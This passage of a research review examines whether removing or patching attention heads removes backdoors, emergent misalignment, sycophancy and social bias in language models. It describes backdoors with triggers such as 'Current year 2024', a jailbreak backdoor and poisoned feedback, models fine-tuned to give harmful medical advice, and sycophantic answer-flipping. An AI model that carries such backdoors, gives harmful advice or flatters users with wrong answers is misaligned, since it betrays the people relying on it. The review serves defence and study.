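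For Llama-2, the improvement almost disappeared when reworded refusals were counted. With 32 heads removed, the model gave the exact trained sentence on 167 of the 256 new prompts, which left 89 apparent successes. But 58 of those answers contained some variation of "We are sorry", and most of the others were refusals too. Removing the heads had changed the wording, but the model still refused about 99 per cent of the triggered prompts, so the success rate was about 1 per cent rather than the apparent 30 per cent or more.

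Qwen2.5 did improve as more heads were removed, giving more good answers to triggered prompts. But it also gave more wrong answers, so some of the fall in its attack success rate (ASR) came from wrong answers replacing refusals.

### Damage to answers without the trigger

The same researcher graded answers to prompts without the trigger, where a successful removal should change nothing. Both models gave worse answers and refused harmless requests more often.

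In both models, every setting that weakened the backdoor also harmed ordinary answers. In Qwen2.5, removing two heads was enough to cause this harm, but the attack success rate on triggered prompts didn't start to fall until four were removed. In Llama-2, the harm appeared at 32 heads, the only number that affected the backdoor.

Oddly, removing heads chosen for promoting a refusal caused more refusals. Some of these heads may help the model distinguish triggered prompts from ordinary ones, so that without them the trained refusal spreads to prompts that have no trigger. The experiment can't test this because it has no comparison with removing randomly chosen heads.

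Qwen2.5 gave slightly more good answers to ordinary prompts after its top-ranked head was removed. The backdoor training had lowered the general quality of its answers, and the researcher suggests, with little confidence, that this head was partly responsible for that decline.

According to the researcher, ICLR, another machine-learning conference, had rejected an earlier version of the original paper. A reviewer of that version pointed out that anyone can reduce ASR to zero if the model doesn't have to remain usable.

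One researcher did the repetition, and it covers only one of the three backdoors, so it doesn't overturn the large cuts for Llama-2's changed label and jailbreak, which still need a similar check. It also relies on a language model to judge the answers. The researcher graded 280 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 256 of them (91.4 per cent). After reviewing the 24 disagreements alongside the judge's reasoning, the researcher decided that the judge had been wrong in 13 cases and their own grade in 11. This gives the judge an accuracy of 95.4 per cent, assuming that both were right whenever they agreed.

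Errors of this size matter little for the Llama-2 result, because "We are sorry" is plainly a refusal. Good, strange and wrong answers are harder to tell apart, so the exact amount of damage to ordinary answers is less certain.

### Subtracting the heads' average output

Yu and colleagues also used the ranking against a backdoor without zeroing any heads. They averaged the output of each of the 32 top-ranked heads over triggered prompts and added these averages into a single vector. They then subtracted the vector from the residual stream at the last prompt token, after one chosen layer.

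By the original definition of ASR, this worked much better than removing the same 32 heads:

| Model and backdoor | Before | 32 heads removed | Vector subtracted | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, changed label | 100.0% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 92.3% |
| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 100.0% | 69.5% | 4.7% | 89.8% |
| Llama-2, jailbreak | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5, changed label | 91.9% | 30.6% | 0.0% | 89.7% |
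| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100.0% | 90.6% | 25.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen2.5, jailbreak | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 73.1% |

The last column is an average over ten vectors, each built from 32 random heads. It shows that the effect comes from the selected heads' outputs and not just from disturbing the residual stream. However, the figures for the selected heads come from the layer with the lowest ASR on the same test results, so they probably overstate the effect somewhat. The researchers suggest that grouped-query attention may explain the weaker effect on Qwen2.5's refusal and jailbreak, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

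Subtracting the vector doesn't show that the behaviour needs these heads. It cancels a signal at one point in the residual stream, and can push the stream past its normal value in the opposite direction. The vector also includes the outputs of heads in later layers, which haven't run yet when the researchers subtract it.

The independent repetition also found that refusals in other words explained much of this success. Subtracting the vector after layer 20 of Llama-2 brought ASR below 5 per cent, but 69.5 per cent of the answers were exactly "Sorry. I can not help with that." To allow for this, the researcher defined a behavioural attack success rate from the share of good answers to triggered prompts after the subtraction, $G_{\text{after}}$, and the share the backdoored model gives without a trigger, $G_{\text{clean}}$:

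$$\text{behavioural ASR} = 1 - \frac{G_{\text{after}}}{G_{\text{clean}}}$$

At the best layer, Llama-2 gave good answers to 30.5 per cent of triggered prompts and 65.6 per cent of prompts without a trigger, so its behavioural ASR was 54 per cent. That is a reduction of 46 per cent, compared with 95 per cent under the original definition of ASR. For Qwen2.5, the reduction was 28 per cent rather than 75 per cent.

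The choice of measure also changed which layer looked best. In Llama-2, subtracting the vector after layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers as subtracting it after layer 20, and fewer than half as many refusals. The behavioural rate can also mislead, because if the subtraction removes the backdoor but damages the model, the bad answers count as evidence that the backdoor survived. The separate grades are therefore more informative than the single figure.

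### Flattening the attention of one head

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) report a very different result, that changing a single head can cut ASR by 38.2 to 60.2 per cent. They also used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the trigger "Current year 2024", but trained the model to add "Aha" before its answer when judging the sentiment of a sentence.

The researchers left the head's output in place and flattened its attention. They multiplied the head's query and key matrices by a number close to zero, which makes all the attention scores nearly equal. With value vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$, the head's result at token $i$ becomes a plain average over the tokens so far:

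$$r_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} v_j$$

The head can no longer pick out the trigger, but it still writes to the residual stream. The table shows how much the attack success rate (ASR) fell when the researchers flattened heads one at a time in the layers they identified as critical. The new triggers are part of their defence, which trains two more backdoors into the model and later retrains it to answer normally.

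| Trigger | Average fall | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before the new backdoors | 40.2% | 39.8% | 43.2% |
| New trigger I | 53.6% | 38.2% | 60.2% |
| New trigger II | 47.8% | 38.8% | 51.4% |
| Original, after the new backdoors | 93.6% | 72.4% | 99.2% |

The range of 38.2 to 60.2 per cent comes from the triggers the defenders added. For the attacker's own trigger, the range before the defence was 39.8 to 43.2 per cent. The paper calls these figures a "drop rate" but gives no formula, so they could be percentages of the starting ASR or percentage points. For the attacker's trigger the two are the same, because its ASR started at 100 per cent, and a drop of 40 leaves it at about 60. For the added triggers, it is unclear which is meant.

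These results are hard to reconcile with a backdoor that depends on a few specialised heads. Before the defence, altering any one of the heads tested for the original trigger caused almost the same fall. Lin and colleagues found something similar in a model that other researchers had given a jailbreak backdoor by corrupting the human feedback used to train it. Flattening one head in layer 5 or layer 11 cut ASR by 97 per cent, averaged over all the heads in the layer. It seems unlikely that every head in a layer is separately essential for recognising one trigger.

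The replacement may do some of the damage. A head that normally adds almost nothing to the residual stream now adds an average of all the value vectors, which could disturb later layers even if the head had no part in the backdoor. In Qwen2.5-7B, seven query heads share each set of keys, so shrinking one key matrix would flatten all seven. Accuracy figures for the models with flattened heads would help to show whether the change was specific to the backdoor, but the paper gives none.

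The trained behaviour also differs from a fixed refusal. "Aha" is a short addition at the start of an answer, so a small change in the probability of the first token may be enough to prevent it. Yu and colleagues used LoRA, whereas this backdoor came from training all the model's parameters. Any of these differences could explain why flattening one head had more effect here than zeroing eight heads had on Qwen2.5's fixed refusal.

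Further training also changed which layers mattered. In the sentiment model, the critical layer moved from 18 to 4 after the defenders added their two backdoors. In the jailbreak model, the average effect of flattening a head in layers 5 and 11 dropped to about 20 per cent, while in layer 7 it rose from 19 to 96 per cent. A list of important heads may therefore be out of date as soon as someone fine-tunes the model again.

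### Pruning heads without knowing the trigger

All the experiments so far used triggered prompts to decide which heads to remove or to find the critical layers. Someone who downloads a model usually doesn't know whether it has a backdoor, let alone what the trigger is. One approach is to prune the heads that matter least on clean text, in the hope that these include the heads that respond only to the trigger.

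*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) tests six versions of this idea on BERT, the small text-analysis model from the early pruning experiments. The backdoors made BERT classify negative film reviews as positive when the text had a certain sentence structure or imitated the style of poetry or the Bible. The gradient-based version ranks heads by how strongly the loss on clean examples responds to their key weights. It removes the lowest-ranked heads in steps until accuracy falls below 85 per cent, restores heads removed in the last step, and fine-tunes the pruned model on clean data.

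The table shows the share of negative examples that the model still classified as positive, with the variation between runs.

| Defence | Sentence-structure trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data | 41.7 ± 4.0% | 35.4 ± 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 33.4 ± 3.9% | 28.2 ± 3.8% |
| Best of the six pruning methods | 31.7 ± 0.9% | 28.1 ± 1.5% |

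Pruning seems to work better than ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy on clean text stayed at about 92 per cent or above. But fine-tuning at a higher learning rate did almost as well without removing any heads. A different pruning method worked best for each trigger, so a defender who didn't know the trigger couldn't have known which method to choose. These results give little reason to think that the backdoors sat in heads the model didn't otherwise need.

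Results on larger models are similar. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested PURE, an existing defence, on ten backdoored classifiers built from Llama-2-7B. PURE prunes heads that focus abnormally on single tokens, then normalises the attention of the rest. It lowered ASR from 76–89 per cent to 28–47 per cent and reduced accuracy on clean text by 1 to 5 points.

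Jin and colleagues argue that PURE suits single-word triggers because heads concentrate on that one word. A trigger spread over a whole sentence also spreads the attention, so the heads don't stand out. The BERT results fit this explanation. On sentiment, PURE left ASR at 17 per cent for an inserted-word trigger and 35 per cent for a sentence-structure trigger.

Their measurements suggest that many heads may attend to the trigger in the same way, which could be another reason why pruning leaves so much of the behaviour intact. They compared the attention patterns of pairs of heads in backdoored Llama-2 models, where a similarity of 1 means identical patterns. For one of the backdoors, the most similar 1 per cent of pairs had a similarity above 0.915 on clean inputs and above 0.992 on triggered ones. If many heads do attend to the trigger in the same way, those left after pruning may be enough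 to produce the behaviour, but similar attention doesn't prove that the heads do the same job.

Heads that react to a trigger can also contribute to accuracy on clean text. Jin and colleagues trained suspicious heads to imitate the average attention of heads they considered safe. In a BERT sentiment model with an inserted-word trigger, this alone cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.7 to 18.4 per cent, but accuracy on clean text fell from 92.7 to 83.4 per cent. Further fine-tuning, with a lower learning rate for the suspicious heads, raised accuracy to 91.1 per cent and lowered ASR to 11.2 per cent.

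Removing smaller units may do less damage. Li and colleagues pruned individual neurons instead of heads, and report that changing 0.1 per cent of the neurons cut ASR by more than 95 per cent across six models. The models kept an average of 97 per cent of their performance on general tests. The backdoors and tests differ from those in the head experiments, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

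## Does removing heads remove a trait that shows without a trigger?

Changing a few attention heads can greatly weaken some traits that appear on ordinary prompts. But the largest reductions come from experiments that replaced the heads' outputs with those of the model before fine-tuning. Very few experiments have deleted heads from a model with an implanted trait of this kind. Researchers also can't compare prompts with and without a trigger, so they need to compare the altered model with the model before fine-tuning, or with one that has had random heads removed.

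### A stereotype in a single token

Islam and colleagues implanted national stereotypes by training one new token, with every head frozen. They then zeroed the 30 heads that most favoured the stereotyped answer. They did this in five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, for five stereotypes: that a country's people are always late, good at maths, bad drivers, heavy drinkers or fond of spicy food.

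In Llama-3.2-3B, the average stereotype rating, on the judge's scale from 0 to 3, was 1.34 for the original model, 2.00 after the injection and 0.38 after the removal. The injected model should answer like the original unless the prompt contains the new token, so the 2.00 almost certainly comes from prompts with the token. The 0.38 comes from prompts that name real countries, so it measures stereotypes learned in pre-training, which were rated 1.34 in the original model. The paper gives no rating for the trained token after the removal, so the fall from 2.00 to 0.38 doesn't show that the implanted stereotype was gone.

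The 0.38 also includes the effect of a debiasing prompt, which told the model to avoid the stereotype. That prompt alone, with no heads removed, lowered the rating to 0.62.

| Model | Original | Prompt alone | Prompt and heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.49 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.34 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.15 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
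| Mistral-7B | 1.12 | 0.87 | 0.54 |

Removing heads lowered the rating by a further 0.10 to 0.33. In Llama-3.2-3B, most of the extra 0.24 drop came from the spicy food stereotype, whose rating fell from 1.30 to 0.28. The ratings for the other four stereotypes fell by 0.10 or less. In the other models, the spicy food rating was still between 0.93 and 1.35 after the removal.

### Removing heads without the debiasing prompt

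A separate test shows the effect of removing heads more clearly. Islam and colleagues ranked the heads with and without the trained token, and about half of the top heads were in both rankings. They then removed three sets of heads from the original model: first 12 that were top-ranked only with the token, then 12 that were top-ranked only without it, and finally 12 random heads.

| Model | No heads removed | 12 random heads | 12 found without the token | 12 found with the token |
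|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.49 | 1.22 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.15 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.12 | 1.03 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the heads found with the token lowered the rating by 0.43, and removing random heads lowered it by 0.15. Removing any 12 heads might therefore have produced about a third of the reduction, and two-thirds of the original stereotype remained. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing random heads lowered the rating by 0.27, compared with 0.35 for the heads found with the token. The paper gives one figure per model for random heads, without a range, so it doesn't show how much the result depends on which random heads were chosen.

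As the researchers increased the number of heads removed from 1 to 50, the rating fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off, so they settled on 30. But on 45 other stereotypes that the training hadn't covered, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B kept improving as the researchers removed more heads, and they removed up to 180.

The effect of removing the heads carried over to those unfamiliar stereotypes. Llama-3.2-3B's rating was 0.39 originally, 0.24 with the debiasing prompt alone and 0.09 with both the prompt and the removals. The heads may therefore contribute to generalisations about nationalities rather than to any one stereotype.

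The patching test tried to add the stereotype instead of removing it. The researchers recorded the outputs of the 30 selected heads on prompts with the trained token and copied them into the original Llama-3.2-3B. The rating rose from 1.34 to 1.82, or 73 per cent of the way to 2.00, so heads that training had never changed could deliver most of the implanted stereotype. However, the test included no comparison with 30 random heads and covered only this model.

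Removing 30 heads also lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 61 to 56 per cent. Measured above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, that is a capability retention of 86 per cent. The other models lost between zero and three points. Pruning may harm writing more, because the pruned Gemma and Mistral models tended to repeat themselves. The researchers made word choice more random in those two models to prevent this.

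Islam and colleagues also tried the method on StereoSet, a benchmark that pairs stereotyped sentences with anti-stereotyped ones. Mistral-7B preferred the stereotyped sentence in 69.8 per cent of the gender pairs before and 51.8 per cent afterwards. The ideal score is 50 per cent, but a model choosing at random would also get it.

### Seventeen heads from the clean model

In August 2026, an independent researcher described a different kind of experiment in a forum post. The researcher took a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that others had fine-tuned with LoRA to give bad medical advice, ran it and the original model on the same prompts, and copied the outputs of 17 heads from the original into the fine-tuned model.

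To choose the heads, the researcher divided the model into 1,008 units: its 784 heads and 224 slices of its feed-forward layers. The researcher shortlisted the 200 units whose weights the fine-tuning had changed most, then patched each one and measured how far the patch moved the model towards the safe answer on multiple-choice medical questions. A greedy search built a set from the best of these, with a limit on how far a science score could fall. It stopped at 17 units, all of them heads in layers 12 to 19.

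A language model then rated written answers to 36 new medical questions, without knowing which method had produced each answer:

| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads patched from the clean model | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |

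The patched model calculated a child's dose from body weight, whereas the fine-tuned model had recommended a flat 500 milligrams. It also treated chest tightness after one flight of stairs as a possible heart problem. Putting three safe examples in the prompt produced nearly as many safe answers, but nine answers were still unsafe.

The comparison with random units used only the multiple-choice questions. Patching the 17 selected units raised the margin between the safe and unsafe answers by 8.0 logits, and patching 17 random ones raised it by 1.5. But patching the selected units also raised the margin on unrelated science questions by 4.3, versus 0.2 for the random ones, so part of the effect wasn't specific to medicine. Nobody has checked how many safe answers the model would write after a random patch.

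This experiment replaced the heads' outputs and deleted nothing, so each patched head still did what it did in the clean model. If fine-tuning had introduced the bad advice at layer 5, copying clean outputs from layers 12 to 19 could still correct it. The result shows that most of the trait passes through those 17 heads, but not that it started there or that the model could work without them.

The researcher repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with similar training. At first it hardly worked, because the search stopped after five units under a limit tuned to Qwen's science scores. After trying 13 settings, the researcher got a set of 14 units. Patching them raised the model's safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, while its clean version gave 24. Trying so many settings makes this weaker evidence than a repeat with a fixed method.

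Both experiments used one training run per model, a few dozen questions, and a language model instead of doctors to judge the advice. The researcher describes the work as exploratory and trusts the direction of the results more than the exact numbers.

### Changed weights and the failed reverse test

Fine-tuning can greatly change some parts of a model while the behaviour depends more on others. Among the units in the Qwen search, the rank correlation between the size of the weight change and the effect of patching was −0.167. A value of 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly, and 0 would mean they had no consistent relation. Choosing the most heavily changed heads would therefore have been a poor way to find the important ones.

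The figure may not be reliable, though. The researcher patched only the 200 units with the largest changes, and leaving out the other 808 could hide a relation across the whole model. The post also says the LoRA changed only feed-forward matrices. If so, no head's weights changed, and all 200 shortlisted units should have come from the 224 feed-forward slices. Since the search found 17 heads, either the LoRA also changed attention weights or the shortlist wasn't made as described.

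The researcher also tried to give the clean model the trait. This reverse test used a single direction, the average difference between the two models' residual streams on medical prompts, instead of the 17 heads.

| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Direction added to the clean model | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Random direction added to the clean model | 12 | 2 | 1 |
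| Fine-tuned model | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Direction removed from the fine-tuned model | 6 | 4 | 5 |

When the model wrote its own answers, adding the direction produced only one more unsafe answer than adding a random direction of the same size. On multiple-choice questions, adding the direction had eliminated the margin in favour of the safe answer, lowering it from 25.1 to −0.2 logits, while the random direction lowered it only to 19.9. A large change in logits can evidently leave most written answers intact.

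The researcher suggests that fine-tuning only changed how the model's existing parts worked together, and created no compact new mechanism that could be moved into another model. But nobody has tried copying the 17 heads' outputs from the fine-tuned model into the clean one, which would be the direct reverse of the successful experiment. That might transfer the bad advice even though the single direction didn't.

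### Five heads in three misaligned models

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, ran a better-controlled test on a smaller model. They used LoRA to fine-tune three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Each version also gave harmful answers to questions outside its training topic, an effect called emergent misalignment. On 168 such questions, 27 to 35 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

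For each version, the researchers copied heads' outputs into the original model and chose the five heads that moved its residual stream most towards a direction typical of misaligned answers. They measured the shift at layer 23, so only heads in earlier layers could qualify. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three versions.

They then replaced the five heads' outputs with those of the original model at every token and sampled 16 answers to each of nine questions. The table shows the share of misaligned answers. The random figures are averages over ten sets of five heads from the same layers.

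| Training topic | No heads replaced | Five selected heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In every version, replacing the selected heads left fewer misaligned answers than replacing any of the ten random sets did. The number of coherent answers rose, so broken text can't explain the result. The effect is least certain for medical advice, where the difference from random heads was 10.6 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.7 to 20.2.

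Replacing the heads changed the number of correct answers on 30 simple maths questions by at most one, but such a small, easy test would detect little besides severe damage. The researchers also replaced the same five heads in a model fine-tuned on harmless medical advice. Its preference between misaligned and aligned answers hardly changed, as expected if the effect depends on the harmful training.

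Haseeb and Tahir also ran a small test of removing heads. On ten pairs of answers, they measured each model's average log-probability per token for a fixed misaligned answer minus that for an aligned one. Fine-tuning had raised this difference by about 0.29 in all three versions. Zeroing the five heads lowered it by 0.066 for medical advice, 0.148 for finance and 0.110 for sports, while zeroing one random set lowered it by at most 0.017.

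Written answers can change more than those modest changes in the preference score suggest. In the finance version, replacing just the three shared heads lowered the preference by 0.12 on the nine test questions, and replacing all five cut misaligned answers by three-quarters on the same questions. Zeroing heads might therefore also change written answers a lot, but Haseeb and Tahir didn't sample answers from the zeroed models.

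The three shared heads seem to have a similar effect in each version. Copying their outputs from one misaligned version into another restored 59 to 119 per cent of the preference that the original model's outputs had removed. However, all three versions started from the same model and used the same random seed, so models from other training runs might rely on different heads.

### Comparing what remained

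The next table shows these results as trait retention. For Qwen2.5-3B's written answers, the calculation assumes that the original model would have given no misaligned answers.

| Model and training | Change to the heads | Measure | Trait retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, stereotype in a new token | 30 zeroed | Rating with the trained token | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical advice | 17 replaced | Safe written answers | 11% |
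| Llama-3.1-8B, medical advice | 14 units replaced | Safe written answers | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, medical advice | 5 replaced | Misaligned written answers | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, financial advice | 5 replaced | Misaligned written answers | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, extreme sports | 5 replaced | Misaligned written answers | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, medical advice | 5 zeroed | Preference between fixed answers | 77% |
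| Qwen2.5-3B, financial advice | 5 zeroed | Preference between fixed answers | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, extreme sports | 5 zeroed | Preference between fixed answers | 62% |

Replacing 17 heads left much less of the medical trait than replacing five, but the number of heads is only one possible reason. The 17-head test used questions on medicine, the topic of the training, whereas the five-head test measured harm on other topics. The 17 heads were also chosen by a greedy search, while Haseeb and Tahir chose their five by ranking the heads once.

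Only the last three rows report measurements of an implanted trait after heads were removed. These measurements are based on ten pairs of answers and may include changes unrelated to fine-tuning.

### Sycophancy in ordinary chat models

Researchers can study sycophancy without implanting it, usually by comparing the same model with and without pressure from the user. Any reduction they measure this way is a reduction in the effect of that pressure, so it doesn't show how much of a trained change remains.

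Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, zeroed heads in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked multiple-choice science questions, then asked them again with a wrong opinion such as "I believe the answer is (B)". For the experiments on heads, they kept only questions where the opinion changed a correct answer to the wrong one the user had named, so the sycophancy rate started at 100 per cent. Such opinions could flip Llama-3.1-8B's answer on about a third of the questions it reliably knew.

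A few heads in the first half of Llama's layers bring the user's opinion to the end of the prompt, before later heads retrieve the answer. Replacing the outputs of the four most influential of these heads with their outputs from the prompt without an opinion reduced the sycophancy rate to 13.5 per cent.

Zeroing heads also reduced sycophancy. Removing a single one of these heads restored up to 44 per cent of the correct answers and lowered accuracy on prompts without an opinion by at most 6 per cent. Removing a small set of them eliminated most of the sycophancy. The researchers had ranked the heads partly by how little their removal reduced ordinary accuracy, which helps to explain why the drop was small. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion passed through more heads.

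Chen and colleagues repeated the patching in the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, and seven of the ten most influential early heads were the same as in the chat model. But the chat model's ten strongest heads had more than twice as much effect in that model as in the pretrained one. The later heads, which retrieve answers, had almost the same effect in both. In this case, post-training seems to have strengthened a route for opinions that already existed.

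The top heads also varied with how the user applied pressure. Eight of the top ten stayed the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, but only four did when the user just asked "Are you sure?" Several of the others held information about the model's original correct answer, which they may help to suppress. Removing the heads that carry the user's stated opinion may therefore leave a model that still changes its answer when the user expresses doubt.

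### Steering heads under simple doubt

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied this second kind of pressure in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They trained linear probes to tell sycophantic replies from firm ones, then steered the model away from sycophancy by adding a vector to the outputs of the best-scoring heads. They did not remove any of these heads.

The table shows how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it.

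| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Heads steered in a random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Heads steered away from sycophancy | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Feed-forward layers steered away from sycophancy | 43.9% | 44.4% |

Steering the heads worked best in both models, but steering in a random direction produced about a third as large a reduction in Llama. On MMLU questions, Llama's rate fell from 63.9 to 58.8 per cent with steering and to 58.3 per cent with the instruction alone.

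Steering also changed more than sycophancy. In Gemma, accuracy after the challenge rose from 42.6 to 53.6 per cent, but more than half of that gain came from the model correcting wrong answers when challenged, and the rest from keeping correct ones. The result shows that these heads are useful places to intervene, but not whether sycophancy depends on them.

### Side effects and opposite effects

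In one test in the August study, the researcher zeroed parts of Qwen2.5-7B to reduce sycophancy. The chat model already had this tendency before the experiment, and system prompts could switch it on or off. Zeroing nine heads and three feed-forward slices lowered the share of sycophantic choices from 97 to 78 per cent, while the score on a science control fell from 98 to 95.

The researcher counts this as removing about a fifth of the trait. But each question offered two choices, so a model with no preference would score 50 per cent. Measured from that baseline, the removal eliminated 40 per cent of the sycophantic preference. No single head in the layer tested changed the score by more than 3 points.

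Some removals also affected traits that the search wasn't meant to change. The three highest-scoring units were heads in the first layer, and all three passed the science check. But removing each one reduced the model's agreeableness from 99 per cent to 51, 57 and 82 per cent. In another test, the researcher removed 17 units to weaken sycophancy, agreeableness and conscientiousness together, and the share of answers that matched psychopathy rose from 9 to 35 per cent. These results come from one model's questionnaire answers, so they don't show that it would behave badly in conversation, but a check on general ability alone would not have detected the changes.

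Other measurements suggest that sycophancy can be spread across many heads. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examined 96 heads across six layers and found that the ten strongest together accounted for only 1.6 to 4.4 per cent of the effect of whole layers on the model's output. For two of the three forms of sycophancy tested, no head had a selective effect. But this measure covers any change in the output, so it doesn't show how much less often the model would agree with the user without those heads.

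Removing heads can make a model more sycophantic. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) zeroed heads in Gemma-2-2B that respond to false statements, both when the model judges a claim and when a user asserts one. The sycophancy rate rose from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy at judging facts went from 69 to 70 per cent. Pandey argues that these heads signal that a statement is wrong, and that without this signal the model disagrees with the user less often.

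Pandey's result doesn't contradict the reductions that Chen and colleagues found, because the two studies selected different kinds of heads. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion, which picks out heads that carry the opinion, so removing them reduces the user's influence on the model. Pandey compared correct opinions with incorrect ones, which picks out heads that respond to whether the opinion is true. Removing those heads reduces the model's resistance to the user's influence.

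Training can also reduce sycophancy without removing these signals. Pandey trained Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B to resist false opinions, which cut sycophancy by 93 and 46 per cent respectively. Probes still detected the signal for false statements about as well as before.

Removing the shared heads had a less clear effect in the larger models. Replacing their outputs with averages changed sycophancy in Mistral-7B, but the same test did not show that the heads were necessary in a 70-billion-parameter model. Pandey attributes this to redundancy in the larger model.

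## Does removing heads reduce social bias learned from text?

Several studies report that removing attention heads reduces language models' gender and other social biases by 8 to 80 per cent. The models learned these biases in pre-training, so the studies report changes in a raw bias score instead of trait retention. Some of these scores also improve when a model writes nonsense or refuses to answer. Alam repeated one of the methods on two chat models and found no reliable reduction in bias.

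### Differences in toxicity between groups

Zayed and colleagues measured bias as how much the toxicity of a model's writing varies with the group named in the prompt. They tested six models with up to 7 billion parameters and removed up to a fifth of the heads, keeping those that mattered most for predicting text. Gender bias fell in all six models, by 8 per cent in Llama-2-7B and by as much as 39.5 per cent in a small GPT-Neo model.

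Dasu and colleagues later reran this method on the same models and compared it with their own, which uses small neural networks to search for a good set of heads. The table shows how much each method reduced gender bias. The last column gives the best result from removing up to 20 per cent of the heads at random.

| Model | Zayed and colleagues' own result | Same method, rerun | Dasu and colleagues' search | Best random removal |
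|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 19.0% | 27.6% | 32.7% | 22.2% |
| GPT-2 | 19.5% | 32.8% | 36.6% | 27.4% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 39.5% | 44.6% | 39.6% | 57.9% |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 34.7% | 22.1% | 34.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-J-6B | 23.0% | 35.4% | 40.8% | 15.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.0% | 14.5% | 21.0% | 5.8% |

In the rerun, Dasu and colleagues tried removing ten different shares of the heads and kept the one that gave the lowest bias, which may be why most of their figures are higher than the original ones. The next table shows how the removals changed perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

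| Model | No heads removed | Zayed and colleagues' method, rerun | Dasu and colleagues' search | Best random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 65.3 | 78.2 | 74.9 | 100.7 |
| GPT-2 | 43.6 | 58.1 | 52.1 | 56.3 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 35.6 | 47.2 | 41.9 | 54 million |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 17.4 | 19.4 | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-J-6B | 11.7 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 14.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.8 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 9.5 |

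The largest reduction in bias in the first table, 57.9 per cent, came from a random removal that left GPT-Neo-125M unable to write. In GPT-2, removing one random set of heads reduced bias nearly as much as Zayed and colleagues' method and harmed perplexity slightly less, so choosing the heads carefully may have added little. The evidence that careful selection helps is better for the two largest models. In Llama-2-7B, the search removed at most 51 of the 1,024 heads, cut bias by 21 per cent and raised perplexity by 6 per cent, whereas the best random removal cut bias by only 5.8 per cent and did more damage. However, a single random result doesn't show how much such results vary.

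Low bias on this measure doesn't mean low toxicity. Dasu and colleagues give an example in which GPT-2 continued a hostile remark about intersex boys and the same remark about cisgender boys. The toxicity ratings were 0.402 and 0.025 in the intact model, a gap of 0.377. After pruning by Zayed and colleagues' method, they were 0.036 and 0.160, a gap of 0.124. The gap shrank by two-thirds, but the text about cisgender boys became more toxic. (These are single continuations, so they illustrate the measure and not the typical result.)

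Pruning for gender bias often reduced other biases too, possibly because the same heads contribute to several biases. Dasu and colleagues measured biases about race, nationality, sexual orientation and age in all six models, and all 24 scores fell. In GPT-2, Zayed and colleagues found one head among the most influential for all five biases they examined, and another among the most influential for four.

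Some of Zayed and colleagues' results are evidence against general damage to the model, which could also lower every bias score at once. In three small models, pruning heads chosen in other ways mostly failed to reduce the other biases. In DistilGPT-2, pruning for gender bias slightly increased religious bias. This was expected from the head scores, because heads that increased one bias tended to reduce the other.

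### Stereotyped words and pronouns

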